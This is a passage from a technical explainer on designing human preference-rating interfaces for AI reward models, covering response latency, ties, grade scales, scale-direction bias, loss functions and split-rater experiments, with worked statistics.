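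The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded people who gave their certainty the top rating, leaving 138 participants. They conclude that DxHF helps most when raters are unsure. That fits their simulations, in which splitting the text helped noisy AI-simulated annotators. But people rated their certainty after using the interfaces, so DxHF itself may have changed who counted as unsure.

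"Accuracy" here means agreement with the HH-RLHF labels. Each label came from one annotator, as de Langis and colleagues point out, and that person had compared ordinary paragraphs. If DxHF helped someone notice a fault that the first annotator had missed, the study would count the better judgment as an error. The comparison also used only ten pairs. Shi and colleagues chose pairs in which both responses had at least five sentences and their lengths differed by no more than 30 words, and they removed questions that needed specialist knowledge.

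In a smaller study, 36 people tried the full interface and two reduced versions. Agreement was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. With only 108 judgments per version, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so those differences could easily be due to chance. People rated the full version the most useful.

DxHF also relies on a model to decide which claims to fade. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce its own bias, and that the design doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that raters might analyze the claims without reading the response as a whole. The extra 18 seconds may be worth it for factual questions with long answers. Ordinary paragraphs would probably work better for the sky pair, because part of the vague response's problem is phrases like "and stuff".

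### When one response is slower than the other

Speed is harder to control than order. Software can swap the positions of two responses, but each response still arrives at its model's speed. Speed also depends on the prompt, the length of the response, the load on the server and how long the model reasons before answering. Several of these also affect the quality of the response, so they confound the effect of speed on preference. A designer can stream both responses as the models produce them, hold both until the slower one is ready, or add random delays.

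#### Streaming both together

SEAL Showdown streams both responses. It occasionally offers users a comparison during their conversations on Scale AI's chat application, where they can use any of several models. Users can decline before any response appears, so their decision can't depend on which one looks better or arrives first. If they accept, one response comes from the model they were already using and the other from another model that the software selects. The page hides both models' names. Users choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner, or from the current model's response after a tie.

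Scale AI fits a Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms. One is an intercept, which can absorb an advantage for one side of the screen. The other marks the model already in use, which may benefit because the user picked it or because it wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI doesn't describe how it assigned responses to sides. If the model already in use always appeared on the left, the two terms would be identical in every comparison and the regression couldn't separate them.

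Another version also adjusts for differences between the two responses in length, Markdown and loading time. Users preferred responses that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. The next table shows how the adjustments changed some of the rankings. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so a fall from 2nd to 7th means the number of models clearly ahead of it rose from one to six.

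| Model | Rank before adjustment | Adjusted for loading time only | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, but cautions that confounders missing from the regression could explain the pattern. One obvious candidate is how much a model reasons before answering. Each model has its own score, which largely absorbs its usual speed, so the loading-time term depends mainly on occasions when a model was slower or faster than usual. A model may be slow on a hard prompt because it is reasoning more, and its answer may be better as a result. The thinking versions of Claude did beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts in Scale AI's data. The regression could therefore attribute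 the benefit of reasoning to the wait, and the adjustment would take that benefit away from the slower model.

The last column of the table gives another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) falls to 7th when the regression adjusts for loading time alone, but only to 3rd when it also adjusts for length and Markdown. Long responses take longer to load, so adjusting for loading time alone probably also removes some of the effect of raters' preference for longer responses.

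Votes on streamed responses show which model people prefer when they experience its text and speed together. That makes the votes a reasonable basis for choosing a chat model, but they can't show which text is better or how much the wait affected the votes.

#### Holding both until the slower one is ready

Copilot Arena shows both responses only once the slower one is ready, which removes any visible difference in speed. However, this makes every user wait for the slower response, and the votes don't reflect the real advantage of a faster model.

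The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely programmers were to accept either suggestion, so the votes come disproportionately from quick pairs and patient users. Both suggestions arrive together, so a delay doesn't directly favor one over the other. To shorten the wait, Chi and colleagues chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

When Chi and colleagues adjusted their ranking for speed and length, the coefficient for latency, the time a model took to respond, was −0.17 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.00). Taken literally, this coefficient means that a one-unit increase in their standardized latency difference would lower a suggestion's chance of being chosen over an equal rival from 50% to about 46%. Slower responses did worse here, which looks like the opposite of SEAL Showdown's result.

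The latency coefficient can't be an effect of waiting, however, because programmers saw both suggestions at once and had no way to tell which had taken longer. It must reflect either chance, which is quite possible since its interval touches zero, or something else correlated with slowness. For example, a model might be both slower and worse on long or awkward files. The regression also included a penalty that pulls the models' scores toward zero, so the latency term could account for some of the difference between good fast models and poor slow ones.

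Copilot Arena's design prevented speed differences from affecting users' choices, so the regression coefficient should have been zero, but it was −0.17. SEAL Showdown used the same kind of regression on a page where users could see the speed difference, so part of its coefficient may also reflect something other than waiting.

#### Adding delays at random

Random delays remove the confounding, because the software sets how long people wait. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply from GPT-4o. The rest of the text then appeared at the same rate for everyone. Participants rated the replies' thoughtfulness on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.76 with the 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. Participants also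 rated the replies as more useful at 9 seconds than at 2, but their trust in the information didn't change detectably. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

The result supports Scale AI's explanation, but the people excluded from the study may have come mostly from the fast group. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over target, and an extra half-second exceeds that limit when the target is 2 seconds but not when it is 20.

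The speed at which text appears after the first word also affects ratings. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) showed 297 people prewritten text at different speeds. Participants rated its quality higher at 600 words per minute, somewhat faster than most people read, than at 160 or 6,000. Because the text was prewritten, the display speed couldn't change its content.

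People sometimes prefer faster responses, though. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters with different delays, and 25 of them said fast responses were the main reason they chose their favorite. These participants could compare the speeds directly, whereas each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one. Conversation may also make people less patient than a writing task does. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, so we can't assume that a slow response gains votes on every rating page.

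When models respond live, the page can delay a response but can't speed it up. If one model needs 3 seconds and the other 12, the page can hold the first response until 12 seconds but can't show the second at 3. It can show stored responses at any time. For each stored pair, one coin flip can determine which response goes on the left, and a separate flip can determine which appears five seconds late. If responses win 52% of the time when they are on time and 48% when they are late, lateness lowers the win rate by four percentage points. The two flips have to be independent, because if the response on the right were always late, nobody could separate the effect of delay from the effect of position.

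## Choosing the rating scale

Raters can only choose from the answers on the page. The interface's designer decides whether raters compare the responses or rate each one alone, whether they can declare a tie, how many grades of preference they have, what each grade means, and whether they press buttons or move a slider. Each of these decisions changes what a label means, and some change how much the presentation order affects it.

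### Comparing two responses or rating each alone

Rating one response at a time avoids a position effect because only one response is on the page, although the previous response may still influence the rating. It also takes less work when there are many responses. Five responses to a prompt need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Ratings also record whether a response is good, not just whether it is better than another.

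The main drawback of scoring responses separately is that some raters are stricter than others. Suppose a strict rater would give the Rayleigh response 3 out of 5 and the vague one 2, while a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4. Both prefer the Rayleigh response, but if the strict rater scores only that response and the lenient rater scores only the vague one, the vague one wins 4 to 3. In a comparison, one person judges both responses by the same standard and can express a preference even between responses they would have given the same score.

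In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had raters score the helpfulness of each of two responses on a five-point scale and then compare them. The difference in scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, but raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. This correlation probably overstates how well the two formats agree, because the same people gave both labels in one task and could see if their answers conflicted.

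In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, giving ratings and comparisons at different times. Two raters labeled each pair, and their agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) and comparisons (0.43). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighting penalizes large disagreements more. The result is evidence against the common belief that comparisons give more reliable labels.

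A person's answer often changed with the format, though. For 60% of pairs, a rater's two scores implied the same answer as that rater's direct comparison, and for 12% they implied the opposite one. In the other 28%, the rater expressed a preference in only one format. Two different people who compared the same pair gave the same answer 59% of the time and opposite answers 19% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But no rater repeated a format, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

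An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a larger conflict, with ratings and comparisons disagreeing on about 60% of 500 pairs. The higher-rated response lost the comparison in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Different workers did the ratings and the comparisons, so the 60% also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

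The format can also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. They measured how often people preferred these picks to responses from a reference model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated each response alone, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The large advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared, and with 553 prompts, the remaining difference is too small to be meaningful.

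AI judges may have more trouble comparing responses than scoring them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), an assertive or long-winded style influenced their comparisons more than their scores, and they picked winners even when the responses were equally good.

Wang and colleagues found that the two formats worked about equally well as training data. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second gave 93.7, which suggests that each format contains information the other lacks. Comparisons are the better default for a project that will fit a Bradley-Terry model. Ratings are worth adding if the developers also need to know whether responses are good enough to use.

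### Allowing ties or forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues forced raters to choose a response, to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look closely at small differences. But a rater who sees no difference may then choose by position. Suppose 20% of raters see no difference between two responses and always click the left one if they have to choose, while the rest pick each side equally often. The left response then gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes. If the indifferent raters can call a tie, each side gets 40%. However, a tie option also makes it easy for hurried raters to skip the comparison.

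Raters following the HelpSteer2 instructions break ties another way, by preferring the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. This keeps position out of the decision but builds a preference for short responses into the labels. A study that used the data to test whether people like short answers would partly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

Forcing raters to choose doesn't remove ties from the data. Some raters picked a winner and then wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal. In 22% of pairs, the average grade rounded to zero because raters disagreed, for instance when two slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other (grades of −1, −1 and 1).

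The HelpSteer scale has a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for responses too poor to compare. In the instructions' example, a prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is early the next morning. A forced choice would teach a reward model to prefer one mistake to another. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues drop the pair if any rater chooses this option.

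Chatbot Arena's four options also separate "tie" from "both are bad". Analysts often merge the two. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, counts cases with two poor responses as ties. Merging them loses information a developer would want, since two bad answers require different work from two good ones.

#### What ties mean in arena votes

Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three sets of arena votes, 30% to 40% of which were ties. They predicted each vote in order from the current scores, then updated the scores. Skipping the update after ties made predictions 0.5% to 3.0% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the system still had to predict ties. Skipping the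 update after an equal number of random votes made almost no difference.

Ties were over a third more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy or highly objective, while the gap between the two models' scores hardly mattered. The sky question is this kind of prompt. Most current models will mention Rayleigh scattering, even if they differ widely on harder prompts.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a clearer link between ties and how closely matched the models were. Among Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the share of ties fell as one model's lead grew, with a correlation of −0.58. The two findings are compatible because averaging hundreds of votes per pair removes most of the noise in single votes, so even a weak influence can produce a strong correlation.

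The same paper estimates that, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between two fairly close models, an analyst needs 186 votes if ties are dropped and 300 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. The second figure looks too high because it accounts for the smaller margin but not for half-votes varying less than wins and losses. Correcting for that lowers it to about 235, which is also how many votes a site with 21% ties would have to collect to get 186 decisive ones.

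#### Statistical models for ties

The plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. As Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, explain, Chatbot Arena's developers count each one as half a win and half a loss. Two older models give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, assumes that a rater calls a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold η:

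P(a wins) = σ(d − η)

P(b wins) = σ(−d − η)

As before, d is a's score minus b's, and ties make up the remaining probability. With η = 0.5, 24% of votes are ties when the two models have equal scores, 20% when d = 1, and 5% when d = 3.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third competitor whose strength depends on the other two:

P(a wins) = p_a / (p_a + p_b + ν√(p_a p_b))

P(tie) = ν√(p_a p_b) / (p_a + p_b + ν√(p_a p_b))

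Here p_a and p_b are the strengths of models a and b, and a larger ν makes ties more common. Ties reduce both models' wins by the same proportion, so the ratio of a's wins to b's is still p_a / p_b.

The right way to count ties therefore depends on how they arise. The table shows the score difference an analyst would estimate with the plain Bradley-Terry model when the true difference is 1 and about 20% of votes are ties.

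| Treatment of ties | If Rao and Kupper are right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Half a win for each side | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Neither tie model describes arena votes well with a single tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the fitted ties. When they let the parameter vary between pairs, as a combination of one contribution from each language model, the error fell by a factor of about a hundred. That makes sense if ties aren't mainly caused by the two language models being closely matched. Both tie models can also include the order term β.

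An analyst can drop or model ties later, but can't tell which forced-choice votes came from raters who saw no difference. That is a good reason to allow ties, at least for casual visitors. Forcing a choice makes more sense with trained raters whose job is to look for small differences.

### How many grades, and what they mean

Grades record how strongly a rater prefers one response. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) used four grades, "much better" and "better" in each direction. They left out a neutral option because they wanted every rater to choose a direction. Other projects include one, such as *HEART* (2026), which used a five-point scale to compare how well people and AI models give emotional support.

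In a study by Peng and colleagues, twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. One person used the milder grades for 6% of the pairs and another for 99.5%. Because everyone saw the same pairs, this difference must come from the raters. But the grades also carried some information about the screens. Strong choices matched the majority's choice 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for mild ones, and raters agreed more on the kinds of screen that received more strong grades.

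More grades also create more ways to disagree. Two of these raters agreed on the better screen 62% of the time but on the exact grade only 39%. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for the six grades was 0.49. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues filtered the grades, but much of that rise follows automatically from deleting the labels that disagree.

Asking for more detail may reduce agreement in other ways. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries, and later ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. However, the ranking task also used a new page, and the annotators had used the old one for six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity probably explains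 part of the drop.

Written definitions can make grades depend less on a rater's habits. The HelpSteer2 instructions define them roughly as follows:

| Grade | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | Both follow the instructions and are equally correct, and differ a little in clarity or formatting |
| Better | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | One is correct or follows the instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability |

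The Rayleigh response would count as "better", because the vague one is poor but not wrong. Under these definitions, "slightly better" usually reflects style and "much better" often reflects an error, so a grade of 3 isn't three times as much of whatever earns a grade of 1.

#### The same scale at two companies

Different groups of raters can use a scale differently even when they share instructions. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues hired raters through two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's grades have two peaks, near "better" in each direction, while Translated's have a single peak near zero, with more "slightly better" answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. Another explanation they offer is that Translated's multilingual prompts, which came from a collection of pre-April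 2023 ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easier, and models differ less on easy prompts.

Adding the older dataset to the comparison makes both explanations look incomplete.

| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Peaks | Standard deviation of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Two | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | Two | 2.06 |
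| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One | 1.72 |

Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose grades have one peak, so the company alone can't explain the pattern. The source of the prompts can't explain it either, because the code prompts came from ShareGPT and their grades have two peaks. Code prompts may be harder than the rest of ShareGPT, or Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects. Sending the same few hundred English pairs to both companies would show how much the choice of company affects the grades.

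### Buttons, sliders and the direction of the scale

A slider records a finer answer than a row of buttons. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly argue for continuous ratings because an analyst can adjust them for presentation order, which favors a slider. But raters agree so loosely on four or six grades that much of the extra precision is probably noise. The handle's starting point can also affect the answer. If it starts in the middle, a skipped question looks the same as a judgment that the responses are equal. Buttons with written meanings are the safer default, and a page that does use a slider should hide the handle until the rater clicks on the line.

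The left end of a row of buttons or a slider usually stands for the left response. If raters tend to choose answers near the left end of any scale, the left response benefits, and the result looks exactly like a position effect. Randomizing the order of the responses can't separate this scale bias from a true position effect, because whichever response is shown on the left also gets the left end of the scale.

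Two independent coin flips can separate them. One flip decides which response goes in slot 1, and the other decides whether the left end of the scale stands for slot 1 or slot 2. Suppose that a's score is 1 higher than b's, that slot 1 adds 0.1 to a response's log-odds, and that the left end of the scale adds 0.3. These are invented figures. The two flips produce four conditions:

| Slot of a | Left end stands for | Log-odds that a wins | a's win rate |
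|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slot 1 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | Slot 1 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 | Slot 2 | 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 | 69% |
| 2 | Slot 2 | 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 77% |

An analyst with only the usual scale would have just the top two rows. Half the difference between them is 0.4, which would look like a slot effect four times its true size. With all four rows, the log-odds for a average 1.1 in slot 1 and 0.9 in slot 2, and half that difference is the true slot effect of 0.1. They average 1.3 when a is at the left end of the scale and 0.7 when it is at the right end, so the scale effect is 0.3. Rearranging the responses on this page would therefore achieve little, and the designer should change the scale instead.

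The software has to decide whether to reverse the scale independently of whether it swaps the responses. If it reversed the scale every time it swapped the responses, a would always be at the left end, and its average log-odds would be 1.3 instead of 1. Randomizing the order would then no longer keep this bias out of the ranking.

Reversing the scale under side-by-side responses will lead some raters to choose the wrong response, because they have to click on the right to choose the one on the left. These mistakes pull the win rates in the reversed conditions toward 50%. Keeping the scale in the same direction throughout each rater's session should reduce them, and checking pairs with an obvious answer can show how many remain. A horizontal scale under stacked responses has no natural direction, so reversing it should confuse raters less. In either layout, the reversed scale is only necessary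 in an experiment on part of the data, because random order already puts each response at the left end of a fixed scale about half the time.

### Using grades in training

The standard reward model ignores grades and learns only which response won. Wang and colleagues compared it with two ways of using the strength of the preference. Write Δ for r_chosen − r_rejected, and m for the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The penalties for each record are:

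Plain: −log σ(Δ)

Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

The margin version, from Meta's Llama 2, pushes the chosen response's score further above the rejected response's when the grade is higher. The scaled version, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole penalty, as if a pair graded "much better" appeared three times in the data. The table gives their 2024 RewardBench results and the penalties for a "much better" pair.

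| Version | RewardBench score | Penalty if Δ = 1 | Penalty if Δ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 0.94 | 9.15 |

At Δ = 1, the reward model already scores the right response higher, but the margin version still penalizes it heavily because the gap is too small. The scaled version puts relatively more of the penalty on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, such as those with Δ = −3. Wang and colleagues add that raters make more errors on slight preferences, so giving those labels less weight should make training more robust.

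The 1.2-point advantage is modest evidence for scaling. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each reward model to report, and they wrote in 2025 that the test no longer separates the best reward models. Scaling came first again when they started from a reward model trained on ratings, scoring 93.7 against 93.0 for the margin version and 92.7 for the plain one. But when they used the same three penalties to train a language model directly on the pairs, its scores on Arena Hard, a test of chatbot responses, were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, which differ by far less than the margin of error.

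Scaling can also change which response wins. If seven raters find the Rayleigh response slightly better and three find the vague one much better, the plain penalty favors the Rayleigh response by 7 to 3, but the scaled penalty favors the vague one by 9 to 7. The scaled result might be right if the three raters really care more. But a rater who calls everything "much better" also gets three times the influence of one who never does, and Peng and colleagues' raters differed about that much. Merging data from two companies could likewise give more weight to the company whose raters use stronger grades.

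Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that margins and multipliers are arbitrary, because neither method comes from a model of how people choose grades. They make the same criticism of a third method, which turns grades into probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Their alternative is an ordered logit model, which divides the range of score differences into bands, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries from the data. If d is slot 1's score minus slot 2's and higher grades favor slot 1, then

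P(grade is k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − d)

where ζ_k is the upper boundary of grade k. Take five grades with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For d = 1, the probabilities are:

| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slot 1 much better | 27% |
| Slot 1 better | 35% |
| Tie | 20% |
| Slot 2 better | 14% |
| Slot 2 much better | 5% |

Combining the two grades on each side gives Rao and Kupper's model with η = 0.5, so the ordered logit model handles ties and grades in one formula. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models predicted the grade to within one step on about 85% of pairs not used in training, and they matched or beat the older methods on several tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the reward model predicts the probability of each possible rating for a response instead of a single score.

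Learned boundaries can also account for a position effect, because adding β to d has the same effect as lowering every boundary by β. A developer who keeps the responses in the order raters saw them therefore doesn't need a separate order term, as long as the software allows boundaries that aren't symmetrical around zero. Separate boundaries for each company, or for each rater with enough labels, would allow for differences in how readily people choose "much better".

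## Testing an interface by splitting the raters

Most of the evidence so far on layouts and scales comes from projects that also differed in their raters, prompts or models. A team can measure the effect of its own interface more directly with a split-rater experiment, which randomly assigns raters to two or more versions of the interface, shows every group the same pairs, and compares the labels. This gives a sound estimate of how much the interface changes the labels, but it doesn't show which version's labels are right.

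### Assigning raters to versions

When a team is choosing between a slider and a forced choice with two buttons, it is better to randomly assign each rater to one interface than to randomize every comparison. Randomizing every comparison is efficient, because a rater with unusual tastes then influences both sets of labels about equally. But someone who has just placed ten pairs on a slider may keep thinking in degrees when the buttons return, and frequent changes of format cause mistakes. Assigning each rater to one interface also matches a real project, which would use the same interface throughout. The software should store the assignment with the rater's account, or reloading the page might switch the rater to the other interface.

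Every group should judge the same pairs, since a version that happened to get pairs closer in quality would produce more ties. Within each version, the software should randomize the presentation order for every comparison. The team can then also check whether one version has a larger position effect than the other.

Versions of the interface should differ in only one respect. A slider lets raters leave the handle in the middle, while two buttons force them to choose. If the labels differ, the cause could be the slider itself or the option of a tie. A third version, with two buttons and a tie button, would separate these explanations. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses a similar design to study labels suggested by AI. One version of its page has no suggestions, and three others give increasing amounts of help, up to labels already highlighted in the text.

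Dropouts can undermine random assignment too. If the slider is tedious and impatient people leave, the remaining slider group will be more patient than the button group, so the team should count how many people in each group started and finished. In most of their experiments, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded an inattentive participant, they gave the same pairs to a replacement. This kept the pairs matched across groups, but replacements can't remove the bias if one version of the interface makes more people fail the attention check.

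### How many raters it takes

Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, so 20 labels from one rater carry less information than one label from each of 20 raters. If each rater gives m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 500 raters are split evenly between the two versions, each rater gives 20 labels, and the correlation between labels from the same rater is 0.05. The 5,000 labels on each version are then as informative as about 2,560 independent ones, because the correlation reduces the effective number by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the versions is √(2 × 0.25 / 2,560), or 1.4 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors,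 or about 4 points. The experiment would probably detect a change in a model's win rate from 50% to 54%, but could easily miss a change to 52%.

With the same 10,000 labels, the number of raters makes a large difference:

| Raters | Labels from each | Smallest difference reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6.8 points |
| 500 | 20 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.8 points |

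Asking the same 500 people for more labels has limited value. Even with unlimited labels from each person, the smallest detectable difference would still be 2.8 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,900 raters with 20 labels each.

The correlation also depends on what the team measures. A rater who prefers model a on one prompt may well prefer model b on the next, but people's habits with a scale are much more stable. One of Peng and colleagues' raters almost always chose the milder grades, while another rarely did. If the correlation were 0.3, the smallest difference in the share of strong grades that 500 raters could reliably reveal would be about 7 points. For the position effect, even with a correlation of 0.05, the first slot's share of votes has to differ by 4 points between the two groups to be detected, which means a difference of 8 points between their position effects.

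These figures are slightly pessimistic because using the same pairs in both versions removes some of the noise. The analyst can get a margin of error from the actual data by resampling raters within each version, keeping each rater's labels together.

### Comparing the labels

The simplest comparison is how often each model wins. An answer on the slider counts as a vote for the response on that side of the midpoint. Comparing how often the longer response wins is also useful, because a version of the interface can favor one kind of text without changing the models' overall ranking.

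Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, so the analyst should also compare individual pairs. This requires several labels per pair and an estimate of how much the results vary by chance. Ai and colleagues asked people to compare chatbot answers with and without a visible label on the advertisements, then repeatedly split the preference labels from each condition into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. A split-rater experiment can use such a figure as a benchmark. If the win rates of individual pairs correlate at 0.80 between two groups using the same version, a correlation of 0.80 between equally large groups using different versions would be no sign of an interface effect. A correlation of 0.60 would suggest that raters rank the pairs differently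 under the two versions.

The experiment can also show how raters who would call a tie vote when the page doesn't allow one. Suppose that with a tie button, response a gets 48% of the votes, response b gets 32%, and 20% are ties. If the raters who called a tie would otherwise choose at random, a should get 58% on the forced-choice page. If a gets 66%, most of them probably leaned toward it. Position can't explain the shift if the order was random.

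Preference strengths are harder to compare because a slider and a row of grades have no common unit. The analyst can check whether the pairs that get the strongest preferences on one interface also get the strongest on the other.

Finally, the team can train a reward model on each version's labels, using the same pairs and settings, and test each model on new pairs labeled in every version. If each model predicts its own version's labels best, the versions probably lead the models to learn different preferences. If one model predicts all the labels best, the labels it was trained on are probably less noisy. The team should repeat the training from several random starting points, since even models trained on identical labels differ a little.

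### Five versions of a hate speech task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) followed nearly all of this procedure, but collected labels for single texts instead of preferences between two. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a page that asked whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and each of the 3,000 tweets got three sets of labels per version.

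| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

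With about 49 tweets per person and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, this experiment could also reliably find differences of about 4 points, so the 7-point gap in offensive language between the top and bottom rows is convincing. I am not convinced by the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two versions with two screens per tweet. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for it, which implies a standard error of 0.24 points, but even 9,000 independent labels per version would give a standard error of 0.68. Using the same tweets lowers that figure somewhat, but probably not nearly to 0.24.

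The cause of the low figures on the single screen is unclear. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the two categories together may have led people to distinguish them more sharply. Hate speech came first in the list, so people who ticked only the first suitable box would have missed some offensive language, but that doesn't explain why the figure for hate speech was also low. Kern and colleagues write that they should have added a sixth version with the options reversed.

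They then trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. The models' accuracy differed little on test labels from all five versions. With both classes counted equally, it ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models didn't do better on labels from the version they were trained on. But the page did influence what the model learned. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on the single-screen labels agreed with those of the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

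No version was clearly the best. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the page somewhat, so that a dataset doesn't depend entirely on one design.

### Steering raters toward an assumed formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's choices to fit the formula their algorithm assumes, so they changed the page on which people compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. A person could judge a path by the points collected along it, or by how close its moves came to the best available moves. A path that picks up a coin but heads away from the destination can be the better one by the first standard and the worse one by the second.

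In one experiment, the page showed beside each path either its points or its shortfall from the best moves. People's choices moved toward whichever figure they saw, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate either figure also moved their choices toward it. When they then judged a different game, training in points still influenced their choices, but training in the shortfall had no detectable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation had tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also already close to those the shortfall would favor, which left less room for improvement.

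Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly toward points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly moved people toward the quality of moves instead. Designers therefore need to test the effect of any new wording.

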